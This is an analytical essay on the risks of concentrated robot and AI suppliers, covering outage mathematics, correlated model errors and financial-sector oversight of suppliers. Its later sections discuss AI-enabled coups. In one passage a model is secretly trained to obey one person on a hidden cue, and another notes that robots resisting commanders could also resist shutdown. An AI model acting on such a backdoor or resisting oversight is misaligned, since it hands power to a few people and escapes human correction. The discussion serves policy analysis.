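Waymo's share of the market depends on the area measured. The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* compares its roughly 500,000 rides a week with Uber's 300 million trips worldwide, including deliveries. Within the areas Waymo serves, it took about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix. Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber* attributes these estimates to Yipit, a research company that analyses emailed receipts.

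If a supplier with 15% of rides stopped operating, the others would have to provide about 18% more rides, and higher fares would probably bring out enough drivers. If it had half the rides, the others would have to provide twice as many as before, and if it had 80%, five times as many. Waymo provided all of California's paid robotaxi rides this summer, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, so no other robotaxi company could fill the gap there. For now, a robotaxi outage like the one in Wuhan does more harm to people stuck behind the stopped cars than to those who wanted a ride.

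Hospital delivery robots carry medicines, meals and linen. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the system that controls the TUG, a delivery robot made by the American company Aethon. The flaws could have let an intruder take over the robots, and Aethon issued patches. If the robots stop, nurses and porters can do the same work, provided the hospital still has enough of them. Suppose 30 robots each make 40 trips a day, and a porter needs ten minutes per trip. Porters would need 200 hours a day to make those trips, or 25 eight-hour shifts. A hospital that had kept only five porters would have to choose which wards got their medicines on time.

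Industry estimates suggest that John Deere accounts for more than half of American sales of large tractors and combine harvesters. A ripe crop must be harvested quickly, and neighbours with machines to lend are busy with their own fields. But most tractors can still be driven by hand. When a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning during planting in May 2024, American farmers whose guidance systems failed could stop for a day or steer by hand, but they could not have steered a tractor without a cab.

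Home care meets three of the four conditions and lacks only the large share, because very few robots that can lift a person work in private homes. If care companies start to use them widely, home care will probably be the first service to meet all four.

### Ten suppliers or one

Whether many suppliers are safer than one depends on what else is available when the robots stop. Suppose 1,000 people in a region each have a care robot. In one case, ten suppliers run 100 robots each, and each supplier has a 1% chance per year of a week-long outage. In the other, one supplier runs all 1,000 robots and has a 0.5% chance per year of such an outage, because it can afford better engineers.

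The average service lost each year is

Ten suppliers: 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 robot-weeks

One supplier: 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 robot-weeks

So the single supplier loses half as much. But when it fails, which happens about once in 200 years, it cuts off everybody. With ten suppliers, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is

120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ + smaller terms ≈ 0.000114

or about once in 8,800 years. Even then the outages need not coincide. Three of them would overlap only about once in eight million years.

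Overlap matters because a region usually has some spare carers. If they can look after 200 people at short notice, they can cover an outage at any one of the ten suppliers, or even at two at once. When the one big supplier fails, 800 people go without help for a week. That averages four client-weeks without help per year, compared with practically none with ten suppliers, even though the ten suppliers lose more robot service.

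With few or no spare carers the result reverses. If the carers can cover S people, where S is no more than 100, the average number of client-weeks without help per year is roughly

Ten suppliers: 0.1 × (100 − S)

One supplier: 0.005 × (1,000 − S)

The two are equal when S is about 53. A region that can cover more than 53 of its 1,000 clients does better with ten suppliers, and a region that can cover fewer does better, on average, with the single reliable supplier.

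### Suppliers behind the suppliers

The calculation assumes that the ten suppliers fail independently. Suppose instead that all ten rent their servers from the same cloud provider, and that half of each supplier's 1% risk is the risk that this provider fails. Each supplier is as reliable as before, but the whole region now loses its robots at the same time, as it would if it relied on one supplier, on average once in 200 years.

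| Arrangement | Robot-weeks lost in an average year | Everybody cut off at once | Client-weeks without help in an average year, with carers for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5 | Once in 200 years | 4 |
| Ten independent suppliers | 10 | Practically never | Practically none |
| Ten suppliers on one cloud | 10 | Once in 200 years | 4 |
| Ten suppliers on two clouds | 10 | Once in about a million years | 3 |
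| Ten suppliers on five clouds | 10 | Practically never | Practically none |

The region with ten suppliers on one cloud loses twice as much service as it would with the single supplier, and is just as exposed to a total stoppage. Adding a second cloud helps little, because a failure of either one still stops 500 robots and the carers can cover for only 200.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula for this effect. If N units each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

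(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the example with one cloud, ρ is about 0.5, so using ten suppliers reduces the variance in the share of robots out of service to 55% of its value with one such supplier, and using a thousand would reduce it only to about 50%.

A shared AI model can create the same dependence. The ten suppliers might build different robots but all rent the same model to plan their movements. If its developer withdrew it, all ten would lose it on the same day, as Anthropic's customers around the world lost two models after the US Commerce Department's order in June. Even if the model stays available, it can make the same mistake in every robot. Adding a second AI agent as a backup or a check doesn't help much if it runs on the same model, because both may fail on the same input and their agreement will look like confirmation, as *Risk Analysis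 Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out.

Using models from different companies reduces this risk, though perhaps not by much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models also made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

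Ross and colleagues found something similar when they gave 64 trading scenarios to seven models. They removed the part of each model's behaviour explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behaviour matched, and having the same developer made no significant difference. Adding more models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model.

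In simulated markets, these shared habits were harmless as long as the information was good, and prices came closer to true values as more AI traders took part. When every trader read the same false commentary, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of AI traders reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The equivalent for robots would be a wrong map or a false weather warning sent to every fleet in a city.

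These results come from exam questions and trading games, not physical tasks such as lifting a person out of bed, so they can't show how often different makers' robots would fail together. There is some evidence from robotics. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) studies visual patches that can mislead several robot-control models, including models the attacker did not design them for.

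### How financial regulators supervise outside suppliers

Banks faced the risk of a shared supplier failing before robot operators did, because thousands of them depend on a handful of cloud companies. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, every financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for computing services. The three European authorities for banks, insurers and markets collect the registers and assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, the critical functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, hear their objections and publish a final list. They published the first list on 18 November 2025 (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)).

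The list has 19 suppliers, according to Sikder (2026) in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. Each has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities and may face audits and on-site inspections. There are few supervisors for this work, about 30 according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements and must write and test plans for leaving a supplier.

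Britain's version started more recently, on 13 July 2026, when the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority began overseeing the first four "critical third parties": Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). The Treasury chooses the companies, usually on the regulators' advice. The regulators can then demand information from a company, assess how well it would withstand a disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. These powers cover only the services the company provides to the financial sector.

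The rules for these companies were ready on 1 January 2025 but did not apply to anyone until 18 months later. HM Treasury (2024) expected each designation to take about six months after a recommendation. A parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate AI suppliers as well as cloud companies (Financial Institutions News, 2026), but the first four companies designated are all listed as cloud and technology providers.

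The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the British parliament, would extend the idea beyond finance by letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as water, energy and health. Its explanatory notes give the example of a laboratory that tests samples for hospitals, according to DAC Beachcroft. Compliance Hub (2026) expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but to have little practical effect until about 2028. A maker of hospital robots might qualify, but a maker of home-care robots might not, because the existing rules on essential health services cover hospitals and other healthcare providers and appear to leave out companies that help people at home.

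### Which of these tools would suit robots

**Supplier registers** would suit robots best. A care company would list the maker of its robots, the cloud provider that runs their servers, the AI model that plans their tasks and whoever holds the signing key. Filling it in would take an afternoon if the maker had to answer the questions. In the example, a regulator who looked only at makers would see ten companies with 10% each and conclude that the region was safe, but the register would show one cloud provider with 100%.

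**Exit tests** protect a service against the permanent loss of its supplier. Once a year, a care company could move 20 clients to another maker's robots and record how long it took before each person could get out of bed safely. The test would expose missing data and incompatible hoists while the old supplier could still help. It would not help a company that needs months to replace its robots get through a week-long outage.

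Clients need spare human capacity in that week, but idle staff are expensive. If one carer can look after five people, standby cover for 100 takes 20 carers, or $800,000 a year at an assumed $40,000 each. With ten independent suppliers, the standby carers would prevent nearly all of the ten client-weeks without help each year, at about $80,000 per client-week. With one supplier, they would prevent half a client-week a year, at $1.6 million per client-week. No care company will pay that. A better option is for the 20 carers to look after 100 of the clients all year round, without robots. In an outage, they could postpone cleaning and shopping and perhaps reach another 100 people. The company would then pay only the difference in cost between carers and robots, and the carers would stay in practice.

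Regions cannot rely on borrowing carers from one another. That works when a flood hits one town, but a faulty update would reach every region that used the same robots.

**Limits on market share** are the bluntest of the four. In a region that can cover a fifth of its clients, a 20% limit would keep any single maker's outage within the cover. But the limit would have to apply to clouds and AI models too, and British regulators have so far found only four cloud companies important enough to designate. It would also prevent some customers from choosing the better product, since the ten small suppliers in the example have twice the failure rate of the large one.

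Extra duties for large suppliers seem better than a ban on growing. According to Insurance Journal, Koopman and Cummings both think robotaxi operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff. For care robots, the most useful duty would be to pass a two-week version of the offline test that a careful customer runs before signing. A cloud failure would then be only an inconvenience. The test would also remove the shared cause of failure, whereas a ban on growing would only limit how many people a failure affects.

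Under DORA, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of a critical supplier that does not deal with serious risks. A similar order against a care-robot maker that serves most of a region's clients would be dangerous, because it would cause the kind of outage that supervision is meant to prevent.

### When the carers have gone

Spare human capacity tends to disappear once the robots work well. Companies stop hiring, experienced people leave, and those who remain get less practice.

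Ride-hailing gives an early sign of how a city could lose the drivers who would fill in if a robotaxi fleet failed. Gridwise, which analyses drivers' earnings, found that Los Angeles drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). Hourly pay also fell last year in Austin, Phoenix and San Francisco, where Waymo operates, while the national median rose by 1%. Researchers told Business Insider that these figures cannot prove robotaxis were the cause. Gad Allon, a Wharton professor who studies gig work, expects drivers to work fewer hours or gradually leave rather than lose their jobs in a visible wave. A city could therefore easily miss the loss of its substitute drivers.

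Trained carers may be harder to get back than to lose. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a mathematical model of finance in which people's skills decline as they rely on AI. The system becomes dependent when AI use reaches a certain level, but cutting use back to that level does not end the dependence, because human judgement has worsened in the meantime. Suppose a region starts with enough trained carers for all 1,000 clients, and a fifth of the remaining carers leave each year after the robots arrive. After five years those left could cover 328 clients, and after 13 years only 55. If the region could then train enough carers to cover 50 more clients a year, it would need three years to get back to 200.

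This decline strengthens the case for a single good supplier. One year later the region could cover only 44 people, below the break-even point of 53, so the reliable supplier would leave fewer people without help on average. But if that supplier failed, 956 people would be without help at once. Hospitals could not absorb them all, and other patients would suffer too. With ten suppliers, about 56 people would be without help for a week roughly once a decade, and local hospitals could probably take in those who needed a bed. A region without carers therefore has no good option, because it must choose between frequent small failures and a rare disaster.

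Researchers who study shared algorithms have a similar dispute over quality and variety. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off, even if it is better than any alternative available to them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes this to the adopters' errors coinciding. Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that several algorithms clearly make better use of information than one only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the others.

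Their main example is hiring. If every firm uses the same algorithm, it may reject the wrong people, but the number of jobs stays the same and someone else gets each one. Care robots are different, because when a fleet stops, the help that one client loses does not go to another. Their point about quality still applies, because a region shouldn't choose ten bad suppliers just to have ten.

It is hard to know whether the one supplier really is better. A company with a 1% yearly chance of a long outage has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a company with a 0.5% yearly chance has a 95% chance. Ten years without a long outage is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of company a region has. The region can far more easily find out how many clients its carers could reach within a day, by holding an unannounced drill once a year.

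## Robot fleets as a source of political and military power

On 22 October 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that he did not feel comfortable building a "robot army" of the company's Optimus humanoids without a "strong influence" over it. Tesla was asking shareholders to approve a pay award worth up to $1 trillion, which could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%. According to *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025), Musk thought a voting share in the mid-20s would give him that influence and still let shareholders fire him if he went "insane". Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army* objects that a country must always be able to remove whoever controls an army, and that generals do not hold a quarter of the votes on their own removal.

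Accounts of Tesla's earnings call differ on whether Musk was uneasy about "wielding" the robots without influence, as Fore quotes him, or "building" them, as Wired does in a passage quoted in The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important*. The difference matters because a chief executive can command robots without owning any shares.

### What votes control

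At Tesla, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. The chief executive instructs the staff who hold the passwords and signing keys. Musk could command the robots through that chain whether he held 13% of the votes or none, as long as the directors kept him in the job.

Replacing a board by shareholder vote is also slow. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A* lists nine directors with three-year terms, three of which end each year, so hostile shareholders would need two annual meetings to replace a majority. The directors could dismiss Musk much sooner, but only if they learned what he was doing. No number of votes gives a company access to robots that buyers have disconnected from it, or a legal right to use force.

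Musk's stake in Tesla has grown since he made the statement, reaching 19.8% by October 2026, according to Mint's *Tesla sets December vote on Elon Musk’s CEO role*. The increase apparently came from an older pay package that Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated. The new award, which shareholders have approved, has not yet added to his votes. He has earned none of its 12 parts, and until he does, Tesla's corporate secretary votes the award's 424 million shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs.

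Shareholders re-elected Musk to Tesla's board on 3 December 2026 with 95.6% of the vote, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm*. Even if he voted all his own shares for himself, about 94% of the other votes supported him. In 2025 he had blamed ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investment funds how to vote, for the risk that he might lose his job. In 2026 both recommended voting against the chair, Robyn Denholm, but she still won with 75.6%, *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung* reports. His fear of removal seems poorly founded at present.

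A merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, could end Tesla shareholders' ability to outvote him, a check he said in 2025 that he wanted to keep. Barclays analysts estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he would own about 37% of the combined company but hold 56% of its votes, because his SpaceX shares carry ten votes each, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. SpaceX also launches military satellites, so Musk would control both a defence contractor and a maker of humanoid robots.

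Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on a merger by 3 December. Holders of half of all Tesla's shares would have to vote in favour, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). If turnout matched this December's 83%, approval would take about 60% of the votes cast.

Tesla's robot fleet is still small. Tesla began making Optimus on its high-volume line in Fremont, California, in October 2026 but has not published a count, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Earlier in the year, an article on the investment site Webull, a weak source, put the total at "only hundreds". The first robots will stay within Tesla. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks and collect training data, with deliveries to other companies from the end of 2027.

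Musk wants to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by then (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). At the December meeting he said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). He also warned that making Optimus at scale is much harder than building prototypes (MarketBeat, *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*). His forecasts for Tesla's self-driving software have slipped repeatedly. For now, the company's largest fleet operating among the public is its cars, including more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas.

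### The argument about coups

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, set out a more general worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The report is mostly about AI systems without bodies. It warns that leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them, that a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Applied to robots, the argument has four premises:

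1. Seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people.
2. Robots could replace those people.
3. A few people can hold command of a great many robots.
4. Nobody else could detect the misuse and stop it in time.

If all four hold, a small group could take over a country whose soldiers and officials would have refused to help.

History mostly supports the claim that people need the cooperation of others to seize and hold power. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but civil servants refused to work for the new rulers, a general strike shut the city down, and the putsch collapsed within days. In August 1991 the Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused.

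Coup plotters rarely need most people's active help. A few thousand troops can be enough if everyone else stays at home, so robots would only have to replace the unit that refuses to take part. Armed robots would be less useful against a strike by officials. They could not have run the Berlin ministries when civil servants refused to work for the Kapp Putsch in 1920, though AI systems that do office work might be able to do so in future.

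Today's humanoid robots can't replace soldiers who refuse orders. China hopes to be able to deploy 10,000 by the end of this year, but the United States alone has 1.3 million active-duty troops, and Tesla's engineers are still struggling with the hands of its Optimus robot. Armed drones are a likelier substitute, since Russia and Ukraine already use them in enormous numbers. Most drones still need a pilot, who can also refuse, but makers are adding software that finds and strikes targets without one.

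Charging and repair also limit a robot force, but charging limits it less. Suppose 10,000 security robots each work 16 hours a day and use eight kilowatt-hours in that time. The fleet would draw 3.3 megawatts on average, which two large diesel generators could supply, so a power company could not stop it for long by cutting off its depots.

The fleet's need for repairs is the better protection. If each robot needs a technician once every 200 working hours, the fleet needs 800 repairs a day, or 200 technicians who each do four. If those technicians went on strike, half the robots would be out of action after about nine days. The strike would hardly affect plotters who won within two days, but it would matter to plotters who had to hold a country for a month. If the robots were ten times as reliable, 20 technicians would be enough, and a strike would take almost three months to put half the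 robots out of action.

Robotaxis could already obstruct a city. Stalled Waymo cars hindered ambulances and fire crews during the San Francisco blackout, when only about 60 of them needed rescuing. Someone who parked all of the city's 1,200 or more Waymo cars across junctions and bridge ramps could delay the police for hours. That might help a coup, but tow trucks would eventually clear the streets, and blocking them would not make people obey a new government.

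The premise that a few people could command many robots is the strongest, because a maker's update system already gives a few people command of every connected robot. The hidden loyalty Forethought describes would make matters worse. If several makers rented the same model, and its developer had trained it to obey one person on a secret cue, robots from rival companies would all serve that person. Nobody can find such a cue by inspecting the model's weights.

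So inspectors might easily miss the preparations, but thousands of robots marching on a parliament would be obvious. The main question is whether people could then stop them. In November, several California Highway Patrol officers needed their cruisers to block a single Waymo car that nobody was directing against them. Officers facing 1,000 cars under hostile command would need either a way to disable them all, such as the state-held switch, or someone inside the company to act against the commander.

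Rival fleets may not balance one another, even when the largest is outnumbered. If three companies have 40,000, 35,000 and 25,000 robots in a country, the two smaller companies together outnumber the largest by 60,000 to 40,000. But if they can turn only half their robots to the country's defence within a day, the largest leads by 40,000 to 30,000. Its advantage is greater still if its robots are in the capital and the others are in distant warehouses. The balance also fails if the companies share a cloud provider or an AI model, or if their owners collude. The rivals could defend the government only with robots able to use force, so this protection requires several dangerous fleets instead of one.

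The argument fails for the robots of 2026, but it is plausible for a country that has replaced most of its police or soldiers with machines. This makes governments a greater worry than Tesla. A private maker would have to arm its robots, hide the plan and defeat an army, while a president would already command the automated army. But the president would depend on the models that drove the robots, and would have few people left to stop the robots if they did not follow orders.

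### When a maker refuses a government

Governments have the opposite fear, that a private maker could obstruct lawful orders. The closest real dispute was over AI models, not robots. Anthropic wanted assurances that its model Claude would not be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government would not accept any limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

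The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

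The ruling does not bind robot makers, but its reasoning would apply to them too. If being able to influence a product after sale is enough to make a supplier a risk, then nearly every maker of connected robots is a risk, including those that have never refused a government request.

It seems better to focus on what a robot maker could do in the middle of an operation. If a company declines to sell or writes limits into the contract, the government can still buy elsewhere, but if it switches off 300 rescue robots during a flood, people are left stranded on their roofs. The government can prevent such a shutdown by running the robots on its own servers and requiring its own signature on every update, which doesn't punish anyone for their opinions.

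Removing the maker's access also removes an outside check on the government, because a maker that can block lawful orders can also block unlawful ones. For armed robots, removing it still seems the right choice, because an elected government answers to voters and courts, while a chief executive answers to shareholders who may have no power to dismiss him. But another check on the government must then replace the maker's.

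### Safeguards against the person in command

Locks and passwords are little use here, since the person best placed to misuse a fleet already has them.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it would fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that need several parties | One person ordering robots to use force | Misuse that the parties agree on |
| Robots that refuse unlawful orders | Attacks on parliaments, polling stations and peaceful crowds | Misuse after somebody retrains the model |
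| Separate military and civilian fleets | Turning household robots into soldiers | A coup by whoever commands the military fleet |
| Limits on ownership | One owner holding most of the robots or votes | Misuse by a hired manager or by the state |
| Court orders against operators | Misuse that continues after a judge hears of it | Anything the plotters finish before the hearing |

Shared signing protects a fleet's software, but a plotter may not need new software, because an order such as "clear this square" can be lawful in one situation and part of a coup in another. A law could therefore require the operator, a minister and a judge to approve any order that sends more than 100 robots against people. The limit would have to apply to the total number of robots sent out over a day or so. Otherwise a plotter could send 4,500 robots without approval by issuing 50 orders for 90 robots each.

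Approval also takes time, so the police will want an exception for emergencies, and anyone attempting a coup will declare an emergency to use it. The rule also gives no protection in a country where one person appoints the minister, the judge and the head of the operator.

Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, and robots could refuse as the Alpha officers did. But they should not be expected to judge whether every order is lawful. Suppose a police fleet receives 100,000 lawful orders a year and ten unlawful ones, and its model judges 99% of the lawful orders and 90% of the unlawful ones correctly. The model would block nine unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones, and the police would soon demand the model's removal. Robots that refused only a short list of acts, such as detaining legislators or closing a polling station, would make far fewer mistakes.

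A plotter could get round the list by telling the robots that the legislators were armed impostors. Human troops would react in different ways and some would go and check, but identical robots would probably all believe the story or all reject it. A robot that refuses an order should stand still and never fight back, because one that resisted its commander on its own judgement might also resist a justified shutdown. The next update could remove the robots' ability to refuse, so it offers little protection unless the commander needs other people's signatures to change the model.

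Separating military from civilian fleets would mean running them on different servers with different keys. This would limit what someone could do with one stolen key and make it harder for a government to quickly take over a million household robots for military use. The separation would never be complete, since a civilian humanoid that can hold a broom can probably hold a rifle, and a robotaxi can block a road without any changes. It would also be hard to maintain inside a company that sells to both markets, as a merged Tesla and SpaceX would.

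Limits on ownership work best against a maker that is buying up its rivals. For instance, a law could help keep fleets balanced by barring any company from controlling more than 30% of the humanoids in a country. Limiting one person's share of a company's votes would do much less. Musk already has less than 25% of Tesla's votes, so a 25% cap would not change how he runs Optimus. Neither limit applies to a state that owns its robots.

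Courts can act against whoever is in command, including a minister. A judge can order an operator to stop, and can fine or jail staff who disobey. Because only a few people hold a fleet's credentials, an order naming them covers everyone who can control it, and gives engineers a legal reason to refuse. But someone has to bring the case, and outsiders may not know about the misuse. Shareholders might learn of it earlier, yet in May 2025 Tesla adopted a bylaw that lets only holders of at least 3% of its shares sue its directors on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $49 billion at early December's prices.

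A court order also needs officers to enforce it, and nobody will do so if the officers are robots controlled by the defendant. A country that automates its police should therefore keep some human officers under separate command. It would not need many, because when a few people control the fleet from one building, a few dozen officers can stop it by entering that building.
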